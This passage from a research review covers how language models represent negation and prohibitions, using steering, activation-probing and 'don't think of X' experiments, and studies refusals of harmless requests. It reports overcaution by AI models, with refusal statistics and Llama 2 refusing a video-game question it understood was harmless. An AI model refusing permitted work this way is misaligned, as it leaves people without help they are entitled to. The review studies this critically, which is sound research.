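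Zhou and colleagues also attribute failures to separate heads that override a sound representation of the negation, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. One of Gemma's retrieval heads cut its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it didn't. Strengthening the changes in failed cases reduced how often the model repeated its original answer from 100% to 58%. But the retrieval heads that Yoon and colleagues examined did not support the original answer more strongly when the model failed, so it is unclear why the correction falls short only in some cases.

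A further experiment used the model's own response to negation as a training target. Yoon and colleagues computed exaggerated scores,

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{negated}} - z_{\text{plain}}), \qquad \beta \ge 1,$$

and trained Gemma to match them, with a larger $\beta$ where the original answer needed a stronger push. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training and from 47% to 85% on five others. A separate breakdown in the paper gives rates of only 67% and 40% for the two groups of questions it compares, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, it suggests that the original response pointed in a useful direction and needed to be larger.

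### From "not X" to "do not say X"

These studies contradict the strictest form of the association view, in which the network never represents "not X". Even small open models represent it, and it changes what they write. The models in the moral dilemma audits therefore probably represented the "not" too, whatever led them to their answers. A weaker version of the view could still be true, because a network can represent a negation and still favor words associated with the negated phrase.

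The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain the word "Madrid", so when a model wrongly gives that answer, the error comes from its learned association between Spain and Madrid, not from a mention in the prompt. A prohibition such as "Do not say Madrid", however, does mention the word, which could make the model more likely to say it through contextual entrainment. But the prohibition also specifies exactly what to exclude, and that information seems to be missing when Gemma answers a negated question.

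The prohibition restricts what the model may write, not what "Madrid" means, so the model has no opposite of Madrid to construct, and almost any other text would comply. The model may also have to follow the instruction hundreds of words later, whereas the circuits that Zhou's and Yoon's teams traced affect an answer that comes almost immediately.

When Rana told a model not to use a named word, most of the measurable suppression occurred in the last few layers, well after the middle layers where Llama and Mistral construct "not X". Prohibitions may use different machinery from negated statements, or the gap may reflect differences between the models and methods. A direct comparison would give one model both "The farm has no sheep" and "Do not mention sheep", then disable the heads that process the first "no". If the model still avoided "sheep" when told to, following the prohibition would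 not depend on those heads.

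## What stays active inside a model told not to think of something

A model can obey a prohibition while its layers still carry information about the forbidden thing. That information might influence the rest of the answer, or it might be necessary for avoiding the forbidden thing. Measuring it can also help compare the three views. If the association view is right, a concept should be nearly as active when a model is told not to think about it as when it is told to think about it. If the model takes the instruction into account, as the other two views hold, the concept should be much less active when the model is told not to think about it.

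### Concept vectors and steering

Testing this requires a measure of how active a concept is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses a recipe that works for almost any word. To get a vector for aquariums, Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and records the residual stream at the last token before the answer. Lindsey then subtracts the average for the same request about 100 other words, such as "bicycles" and "honey":

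$$v_X = h(\text{Tell me about } X) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h(\text{Tell me about } w_i).$$

The subtraction removes what all the requests share, including the fact that someone is asking for information. What remains should be mostly specific to aquariums.

Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model writes,

$$h' = h + \beta v_X,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. In one experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one. With the vector for oceans added, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the vector for vegetables produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and very high strengths often produced garbled text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the same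 recipe to 500 concepts in open models, and describes it as unsurprising that adding a "bread" vector in a late layer can make a model write "bread".

Steering can also replace one word with a related one. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) had models guess words from lists of clues. Some clues, such as "money" and "finance", fit both "bank" and "treasury", while "teller" fits only "bank" and "bonds" suggests "treasury". The difference between the activations for the two words' lists gave a vector that pushed completions of "The government moved public reserves to the" from "treasury" towards "bank". A language model scored the shifts from 0 (none) to 2 (clear). In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 1.28 for sentences that already suggested the target word, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the related word and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. The vectors therefore worked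 mainly where the target word was already fairly plausible.

A vector made with Lindsey's recipe represents a topic rather than an attitude. The recipe records activations just before the model answers a request such as "Tell me about aquariums", which could come from someone who loves aquariums or someone who wants them banned. The vector may therefore also partly represent being about to discuss aquariums. Reversing it doesn't produce a dislike of them. When Lindsey injected reversed concept vectors, the models sometimes detected something, but the words they reported, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no clear pattern.

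### Vectors for attitudes

To isolate an attitude, researchers compare texts that share a topic but differ in attitude. They average the activations for many sentences of praise and subtract the average for matching complaints:

$$v_{\text{attitude}} = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}.$$

The topic contributes to both averages, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels it. Adding the resulting vector should make a text more positive, and subtracting it should make it more negative. But the two sets of sentences have to match closely. Wang and colleagues warn that if the sets also differ in length, grammar or format, the vector may represent those differences instead.

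Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tried to steer models towards sentiment as a whole, without favoring praise or complaint. Instead of a vector they used a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the strongest directions in a set of activations and shrinks the rest. They computed it from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences as

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1},$$

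where $R$ is the correlation matrix of the activations, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ controls how many directions survive. The conceptor multiplies a direction of strength $\sigma$ by $\sigma/(\sigma + \alpha^{-2})$. With $\alpha = 10$, it keeps 99% of a direction with strength 1 and only 1% of a direction with strength 0.0001.

In two Gemma models, the ten main directions in the positive and negative sentences combined contained at least 95% of the positive-minus-negative vector, while the main directions in either set alone contained only about 10% of it. Examples of praise alone are therefore little help in finding what separates praise from complaint.

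Increasing a topic's salience can still change a model's stance. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also built a conceptor for political leaning, using left-leaning and right-leaning sentences equally. It was meant to make politics more prominent without taking a side, but on 300 multiple-choice questions it mostly strengthened the side the model already favored. Gemma-2-2B chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time without steering and 84% with it. Neutral answers fell from 8% to zero, and right-leaning answers fell from 22% to 16%.

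Conceptors also have a NOT operation, $\neg C = I - C$, which shrinks the directions that $C$ keeps and keeps those that $C$ shrinks. Applied to sentiment, it removes both praise and complaint instead of turning one into the other, so it is closer to leaving a topic out than to rejecting it.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested NOT by keeping one concept while removing another. Each question had four possible answers, one about each concept, one about both and one about neither. Keeping abortion and removing LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the abortion answer from 20% to 27% and lowered the probability of the LGBTQ rights answer from 31% to 22%. Keeping sentiment and removing politics raised the sentiment answer from 27% to 33%, but the politics answer stayed close to its original 28%. So the evidence that NOT removes a topic comes from one pair of concepts in one small model,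 at the best settings the researchers found.

### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

These methods edit a model's activations directly, whereas a user can only ask. Lindsey tested the effect of asking in a study that Anthropic first published online in 2025. Lindsey gave a model a sentence to write, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and told it either to think about aquariums while writing or not to think about them. The model was also told to write nothing else, so the written sentence was the same in both cases and had nothing to do with aquariums.

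At each token of that sentence, Lindsey compared the model's activations $h$ with the concept vector $v$ using cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The experiment used 50 words and nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1.

In every model, the concept was more active after "think" than after "don't think", though in most it stayed somewhat above the baseline even after "don't think". Offering a reward had nearly the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the concept was more active after "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" than after the same sentence ending in "punished".

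The gap appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept returned to the baseline by the last layer, so it could no longer affect the next word, but in the Claude 3 models it was still above the baseline at that point. The newer models seem better at keeping a concept active without becoming more likely to say it.

Lindsey also tested whether a positive or negative phrase about the word was enough to create the gap. One pair of prompts included a statement that aquariums do or do not exist. In others, the user said "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", either before or after asking the model to write the sentence. These pairs produced a much smaller gap or none. The gap was also much smaller when the reward or punishment depended on whether the user, rather than the model, thought about aquariums.

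These control statements use much the same positive and negative words as the instructions, but give the model no reason to keep the concept active or drop it. Opus 4.1 responded mainly to what it was supposed to do, so "There is no such thing as aquariums" left the topic about as active as the opposite claim did. The model may still have registered the "no", because both claims are about aquariums and a topic vector isn't designed to distinguish them.

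Later work at Anthropic found other concepts that a model holds without writing them down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It computes

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $J_\ell$ is a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same position or later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after a request to "introspect deeply", words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the list, though the model only wrote the numbers. In another test, "damn" appeared when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. That suggests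 that the network represented the failure as well as the forbidden thought, but it is a single striking example rather than a measured rate.

### Adding a silent baseline

Lindsey's baseline came from the vectors for other words, such as "islands" and "computers", measured on the same responses. Comparing against it shows whether the concept of aquariums is more active than an arbitrary concept, but not how active it would have been if the prompt had never mentioned aquariums.

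*Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* repeats the experiment on an open Google model and adds a baseline prompt that only asks for the sentence. Cosine similarity after "don't think" was barely above this baseline, and the increase was at most a tenth of the one after "think". Lindsey's vectors were poor at distinguishing text about a concept from unrelated text in this model, so the figures use vectors recorded at the concept word itself, which gave somewhat stronger effects in the same direction.

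The study also used a tool that converts an activation into a written description. GPT-4.1 then scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for eight concepts and 16 sentences.

| Instruction | Average score per token | Highest score in each response, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
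| Concept not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Telling Gemma not to think about a concept left the concept more active than never mentioning it, as the association view predicts. In the terms of the three-condition test, this mention effect was about +1.2 points on the average score, and it consisted mostly of brief spikes on single tokens. The stance effect, the difference between the two instructions, was far larger, at about 53 points.

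The written sentences showed the same contrast. Gemma had been told to copy each sentence exactly, but it changed 712 of the 2,500 it wrote after "think", usually by working the concept into them. After "don't think", it changed only four, all of which originally contained the forbidden concept. Told not to think about bread, it rewrote "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" as "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." In these four cases, Gemma followed the prohibition instead of the main instruction to copy the sentence.

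*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports a similar gap between "think" and "don't think" in all 14 open models tested, which range from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. After "don't think", the concept's activity was close to the baseline, though often slightly above it. As in Claude, the gap was much smaller when the prompt merely said something positive or negative about the word.

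*Measuring activation control in LLMs* compares 25 open models using ten concepts. Most models reduced a forbidden concept's activation to about its level without any instruction, but almost none pushed it lower. There may have been little room to go lower, because a sentence about a crowded bus does not normally activate the concept of bread. A harder test would forbid a concept that the sentence normally activates, such as bread in a sentence about a bakery.

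A model with a low score may still represent what it was told to avoid. A reader of *Measuring activation control in LLMs* suggested that a model may represent "avoid bread" in a different direction from "the topic is bread", so a topic vector would miss it. Researchers could look for this direction by replacing "Tell me about bread" in Lindsey's recipe with "Do not mention bread" and subtracting the average for prohibitions of other words. If the resulting vector were active throughout the answer, it would show that the prohibition was still represented after the ordinary topic representation had faded.

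### How an instruction might change what stays active

Unsurprisingly, a concept from the prompt leaves some trace in later text. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would carry a little information about "aquariums" to every later position. It is harder to explain why "think" strengthens this trace more than "don't think" does.

One possible answer involves attention heads, which compare a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier position and take more information from positions whose keys match the query. Lindsey speculates that a model uses the instruction to compute how much attention a word or sentence should get and stores the result in its key. The instruction "think about aquariums" would then act like a tag that attracts certain heads, and "don't think about aquariums" like a tag that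 repels them. Because a promised reward has nearly the same effect as an instruction, Lindsey suspects the tagging could be quite general. It may have developed to handle requests to talk about a topic.

Nobody has yet shown that such a tag exists. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* argues that the mechanism is probably simple, since the gap appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters and shows no clear trend with size. But the study includes few models per family, and many simple mechanisms other than tagging could produce the same pattern.

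*Measuring activation control in LLMs* scores how well models follow instructions about what to keep active, where 0 is chance and 1 is full control. Across saved versions of the open OLMo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.38 before training as an assistant began, then mostly leveled off. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from learning to predict text. To test the tagging account directly, researchers would have to find the part of the key that changes between "think" and "don't think", then swap it between the two prompts. If Lindsey is right, the strength of the concept should swap too.

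### Probing for forbidden concepts

Ramnauth and Scassellati reached a more pessimistic conclusion about suppression. They studied 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm. For each concept, they trained probes to distinguish sentences about it from similar sentences without it. They then applied the probes to prompts that requested the concept, forbade it or didn't mention it.

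The table shows the average scores in Llama-3.1-8B when the probe reads the positions of the words associated with the concept.

| Layer | Concept not mentioned | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

At the last layer, the mention effect on the probe's score was +0.59 and the stance effect was only +0.02, so forbidding a concept left it almost as easy to detect as requesting it. Across the models and methods tested, requested concepts usually ranked highest, followed by forbidden concepts, with absent concepts far behind. Forbidden concepts clearly remain recoverable, but the researchers conclude that the model doesn't show the strongest form of the white bear effect, in which suppression would make a concept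 more active than an ordinary mention does.

The result looks very different from the one in Gemma, where a forbidden concept was almost as weak as an unmentioned one. The scores are on different scales and the instructions differ, but the main reason is probably that the researchers measured different parts of the text. Ramnauth and Scassellati's measurements include the prompt, which contains the forbidden word. The Gemma study measured only the unrelated sentence that the model wrote afterwards. A concept can be easy to detect in an instruction but weak in the text that follows.

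In some of their measurements, forbidden concepts did score higher than requested ones. When the probe read only the last token, the score at layer 3 was 0.67 for forbidden concepts, 0.37 for requested ones and 0.39 for unmentioned ones. The researchers suggest that a prohibition briefly makes a concept more accessible while the model processes the instruction. A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompts. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, whereas "Include white bear in the description" ends three words later. The last token may carry more information about the words right before it than about earlier ones. Moving "white bear" to the end of the request would test this.

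Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how much attention the model paid to the concept. Average attention was slightly lower after a prohibition (0.010) than after a request (0.012), although they had expected it to be higher. But one head in layer 14 directed 0.068 more of its attention to the concept when the prompt forbade it, and it responded more to that prohibition than to one about an unrelated concept. However, the comparison with unrelated prohibitions uses only seven pairs. The five heads they highlight have $p$-values between about 0.004 and 0.016, and a model with 1,024 heads would produce several values that small by chance. Three of the five also stood out in the larger comparison with requests, so they are the most promising candidates.

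### Whether it is surprising to find a word that is in the prompt

The first row of the table shows why a high probe score is weak evidence about suppression. Layer 0 is the lookup table, before the network has processed anything, and forbidden and requested concepts have identical scores there. A word's entry normally persists through the later layers, so a probe that reads the word's own position should find it.

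Ramnauth and Scassellati anticipated this objection and added prompts that never name the concept, such as one that forbids the model to mention "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The scores below are averages over all layers and the whole text.

| Model | Not mentioned | Description forbidden | Name requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
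| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

These results show that the probes detect more than a word's spelling. The networks evidently combine "large", "white", "mammal" and "arctic" into something close to a polar bear, and the result holds across three model families. But the prompt still mentions the concept, since it describes a polar bear instead of naming one. Any reader who understood the prompt would think of a polar bear, whether or not it told them not to.

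The comparison lacks a request that uses the same description, such as "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions." Without it, the indirect prompts can't show how much the prohibition adds to or subtracts from the description's effect. The gap between the last two columns doesn't measure the effect of stance either, because one column uses a description and the other a name.

Lindsey's design handles the problem better because it measures the concept in text that neither names nor describes it. The prohibition did make a clear difference there. Attention can still carry information from the prompt into that text, so a remaining trace of the forbidden concept doesn't show that the model is actively monitoring for it.

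Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the trace of a forbidden concept might help a model comply, since the model may have to keep the concept available to check its output against the prohibition. This resembles the monitoring process in Wegner's theory of thought suppression. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Removing the concept's direction from the activations while the model writes would help settle the question. If the model then broke the prohibition more often, the trace had been helping it comply. If the forbidden word became rarer, the trace had been making the word more likely, as the word-promoting heads in Mann and colleagues' ironic rebound experiments might.

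### How much of the trace reaches the answer

What stays active inside the model matters to users mainly if it changes what the model writes. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's study, the mention effect of −10.0 points and the stance effect of 48.3 points both depend on a 0% naming rate that excludes outputs that broke the prohibition.

The silent baseline and the requests each have 408 outputs, but the direct prohibition has only 375. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the true rate after a prohibition would be 8.1%. The mention effect would shrink to −1.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this many outputs, and the stance effect would be 40.2 points. The model would still have named the concept far less often after a prohibition than after a request, but it might not have named it much less often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

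Even outputs that avoid a word can stay close to its meaning. Ramnauth and Scassellati scored each output's similarity to the concept. The average was 0.275 at the silent baseline, 0.284 after a prohibition and 0.395 after a request. In matched pairs, a prohibition raised similarity by 0.012 over the baseline ($d = 0.23$). If the differences follow a bell curve, the output written under the prohibition would be closer to the concept in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The stance effect, the difference between a request and a prohibition, was 0.11, about nine times as large.

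It is also unclear whether this shift comes from naming the concept. Telling the model not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the average similarity to 0.299, more than forbidding the concept itself did. The exclusions complicate this comparison, because the averages for the baseline and for unrelated prohibitions still include outputs that name the concept. If the 33 missing outputs named it and had an average similarity of 0.5, including them would raise the average after a direct prohibition to about 0.30, almost the same as after an unrelated one. On that assumption, most of the shift would come from having any prohibition in the prompt, perhaps because an extra instruction leads the model to write a different kind of description.

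The shift was larger for some concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Ramnauth and Scassellati treat this as a sign that the suppressed concept continues to influence the text. It may be, but a model can discuss psychiatric care without breaking an instruction that only forbids mentioning self-harm. If the rest of the prompt calls for help with a crisis, such an answer may also be the most useful one. Readers can't tell from a similarity score whether related content is an unwanted trace of the forbidden concept or a sensible way of working around it.

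## Whether refusals follow a message's subject or its purpose

Developers train language models to refuse requests for harmful help. A refusal can depend on a message's subject, such as drugs or violence, or on its purpose. A charity worker writing a leaflet on preventing overdoses has to mention drugs, so a model that reacts only to the subject may refuse to help.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running computer program. The word "kill" also appears in requests about violence, and training a model to refuse more of those can make it refuse the harmless question too.

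The association view would explain this by saying that the word "kill" makes the model more likely to refuse, whatever else the sentence contains. Under the override view, the model detects that the user means a computer program, but a trained habit of refusing overrides that information.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Quoting someone is also a mention. This sense of "mention" is narrower than the one in the three-condition test, where any appearance of a concept counts as one.

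In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trace the distinction between using words and mentioning them to work by Alfred Tarski in 1931 and W. V. Quine in 1940. They apply it to counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hate speech or misinformation. For example, someone who writes that it is inaccurate to call a vaccine an experimental gene therapy has to repeat the false claim to reject it.

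GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. When asked whether the replies were themselves hate speech or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10%, respectively. It made this second error on 15.8% of the replies where it had also confused use and mention, compared with 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the confusion carries over from one task to the other, although some replies may be hard to classify in both tasks.

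They call such errors censorship, but they tested classifiers on collected posts and did not measure what any platform removed. If a platform automatically deleted everything GPT-4 flagged, it would remove about one in ten of these replies.

Both subject and stance affected the errors. Models more often flagged replies containing words such as "mRNA" and "vaccine", and less often flagged replies that used words such as "fake" and "lying" to express strong disagreement. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies to hate speech about Jewish people and none of those about disabled people. Among replies to hate speech, it wrongly flagged 29% of those with quotation marks, the standard sign of a mention, and 7% of those without. However, the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks, and verbatim quotes tend to contain harsher language.

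GPT-4 could evidently make the distinction more often than it did by default. When the prompt explained the distinction with a definition and some examples, and asked for step-by-step reasoning, false alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. GPT-4 still caught nearly as much real hate speech (78%, down from 80%) and misinformation (90%, down from 92%).

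### Matched safe and unsafe requests

To separate the effects of subject and purpose on refusals, an experimenter can compare requests with similar words but different aims. Write $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the refusal rate on harmful requests, $R_{\text{safe}}$ for the rate on harmless requests with similar wording, and $R_{\text{plain}}$ for the rate on the same harmless requests without the alarming words, such as "How do I stop a Python process?" Then

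$$\text{subject effect} = R_{\text{safe}} - R_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \text{purpose effect} = R_{\text{unsafe}} - R_{\text{safe}}.$$

A model that refuses everything has a purpose effect of zero, and so does a model that refuses nothing.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind. It has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones made by changing a few words. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The safe questions include figures of speech, definitions, historical events and video games. *XSTest* has no plain versions, but models seldom refuse ordinary questions, so $R_{\text{safe}}$ is probably close to the subject effect.

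Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6% and partly refused 2%, and it refused all but one of the unsafe questions. GPT-4's purpose effect was therefore about 91 points.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. But some of Llama 2's answers show that it understood the rest of the question. When asked about killing an opponent in Call of Duty, it declined to give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". It also refused to promote harmful activities when asked about killing time at an airport, before suggesting ways to pass the time. Semantic leakage from the literal meaning of "killing" might explain the airport answer, but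 the refusal about the game fits the override view better, because the model mentioned the harmless context and refused anyway.

General safety instructions also made models refuse more safe questions. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals from 38% to 14%, and adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model raised them from 0.8% to 9.6%.

### Rates in newer models

A low refusal rate on safe questions can be misleading without the rate on unsafe ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to give psychologically informed refusals. The trained model refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe questions, fewer than the original model, but it also refused only 17% of the unsafe ones, down from 59%. Its purpose effect, the gap between its safe and unsafe refusal rates, was about 13 points, so most of the improvement on safe questions may have come from refusing less overall.

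In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, many of them small or a few years old. The table shows results on OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests. Another language model judged the answers.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
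| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. If models differed only in how readily they refused, those that refused more harmless requests would give fewer unsafe answers, and the correlation would be negative. If they differed only in how well they recognized harm, it would be positive. A mixture could produce a correlation near zero, although 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. Qwen2.5 shows that a small model can avoid both errors on this test.

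The name of a group may also be enough to cause a refusal. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 12% of harmless prompts about Latino people. However, the prompts about each group differed in more than the name. Changing only the group's name in otherwise identical sentences would show how much the name itself matters.

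Anthropic reports much lower rates for recent models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with harmless and harmful requests from the same 16 sensitive areas, in seven languages. Anthropic ran the tests through its developer API with no system prompt, and on claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless refused, API | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Harmful handled safely, API | Harmful handled safely, claude.ai |
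|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.9% | 99.5% |

These models don't refuse every time a sensitive subject comes up. The claude.ai prompt increased over-refusal in all four models, as safety prompts did in 2023, but by less than one percentage point, while safe handling of harmful requests rose by 2 to 5 points. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0% also suggests that the test is too easy to reveal any that remains.

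The remaining refusals may still cluster by subject. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary that quotes Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests. The requests it refused were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

Users can also get far more refusals than the system card suggests, because Anthropic tested the models without the separate classifiers that screen conversations in its products. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The classifiers probably explain most of the gap between these results and the 0.01% in the table. The product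 may therefore block whole subjects even if the model itself responds to a message's purpose.

### Judging a request harmless and refusing it anyway

A model could refuse a request unnecessarily because it misjudged the request, or it could refuse despite judging it correctly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference in the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the instruction.

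At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmless instructions that the model wrongly refused were closer to the harmless average at the end of the instruction, but closer to the harmful average at the end of the prompt.

The result at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model is about to write its first word there and its activations have to reflect whether that word begins a refusal. The result at the end of the instruction is more informative. Harmful and harmless instructions usually differ in subject as well as in harm, but the two groups don't seem to reflect only whether the subject sounds dangerous. If they did, harmless requests with alarming words should have been closer to the harmful group.

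Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects what the models write. They computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. The researchers then appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No". With harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

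The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusals, since a push towards refusing would favor "No". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because such a push could explain its "No" answers. In a discussion of the researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making words associated with refusal more likely. If so, it would keep the answer at "No" whether or not it changed the model's judgment.

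*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found another difference between necessary and unnecessary refusals. A single direction captured refusals of harmful requests across tasks, whereas the directions for over-refusal varied by task and lay within the clusters of activations for those harmless tasks. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of refusal in early layers. Reducing a model's general tendency to refuse would therefore be a poor remedy, because it would weaken refusals of harmful requests and reduce over-refusal only incidentally.

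Together, these studies suggest that models sometimes refuse harmless requests even though the network contains information that the request is harmless. Llama 2's answer about the video game fits this explanation. The studies don't show that a model has inferred the user's purpose, since a request can be harmless whatever the user intends. A stricter test would apply the same analysis to XSTest's matched pairs, to see whether the activations separate harmful from harmless requests when the wording is nearly the same.

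### When a model can't verify the purpose

Some caution about a subject is reasonable even if a model understands every message perfectly. Many people may send the same request with the same explanation, and the model can't check which of them are telling the truth. Suppose a fraction $p$ of them would use the answer to cause harm $H$, and the rest would each gain a benefit $B$. Answering does more good than harm on average only if

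$$(1-p)\,B > p\,H, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm is 999 times as large as the benefit, a model should refuse once more than one sender in 1,000 is dangerous, even if nearly everyone it refuses is honest.

This argument can't justify refusing to explain how to stop a Python process. The answer would be harmless even if the user were a murderer, so $H$ is close to zero and the model doesn't need to trust the user. The overdose leaflet is similar if it covers warning signs and when to call for help. A model that refuses either request has misread what the user is asking for or given the subject more weight than the request. An unverified purpose is a reason for caution only when the answer itself could do serious damage.

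An answer can be hard to classify even when its purpose is good. In Anthropic's tests on harmful requests, Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5, mostly because of the illegal drugs category. Many of its answers in that category discouraged drug use, but they still failed under the deliberately strict grading because they included procedural details.

Anthropic says its classifiers for Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses on purpose, because the model has greater ability in cybersecurity. It counts these separately from false positives, which are uses the classifiers aren't supposed to block, and says false positives have become less common since Fable 5's launch. A refusal rate that combines the two can't show how much of the blocking comes from policy and how much from error.

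Verifying who is asking can reduce the need for such caution, because checks outside the conversation provide evidence about purpose that the wording of a request can't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

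A model can also ask the user about a request's purpose. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about a request's goal earlier than previous models, for example by asking what something is for before starting work. The model may be unable to verify the user's reply, but the reply can clear up an ambiguous request. Even so, on cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused both malicious and harmless requests more often than Sonnet 4.6.

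## Whether prohibitions work worse than positive instructions

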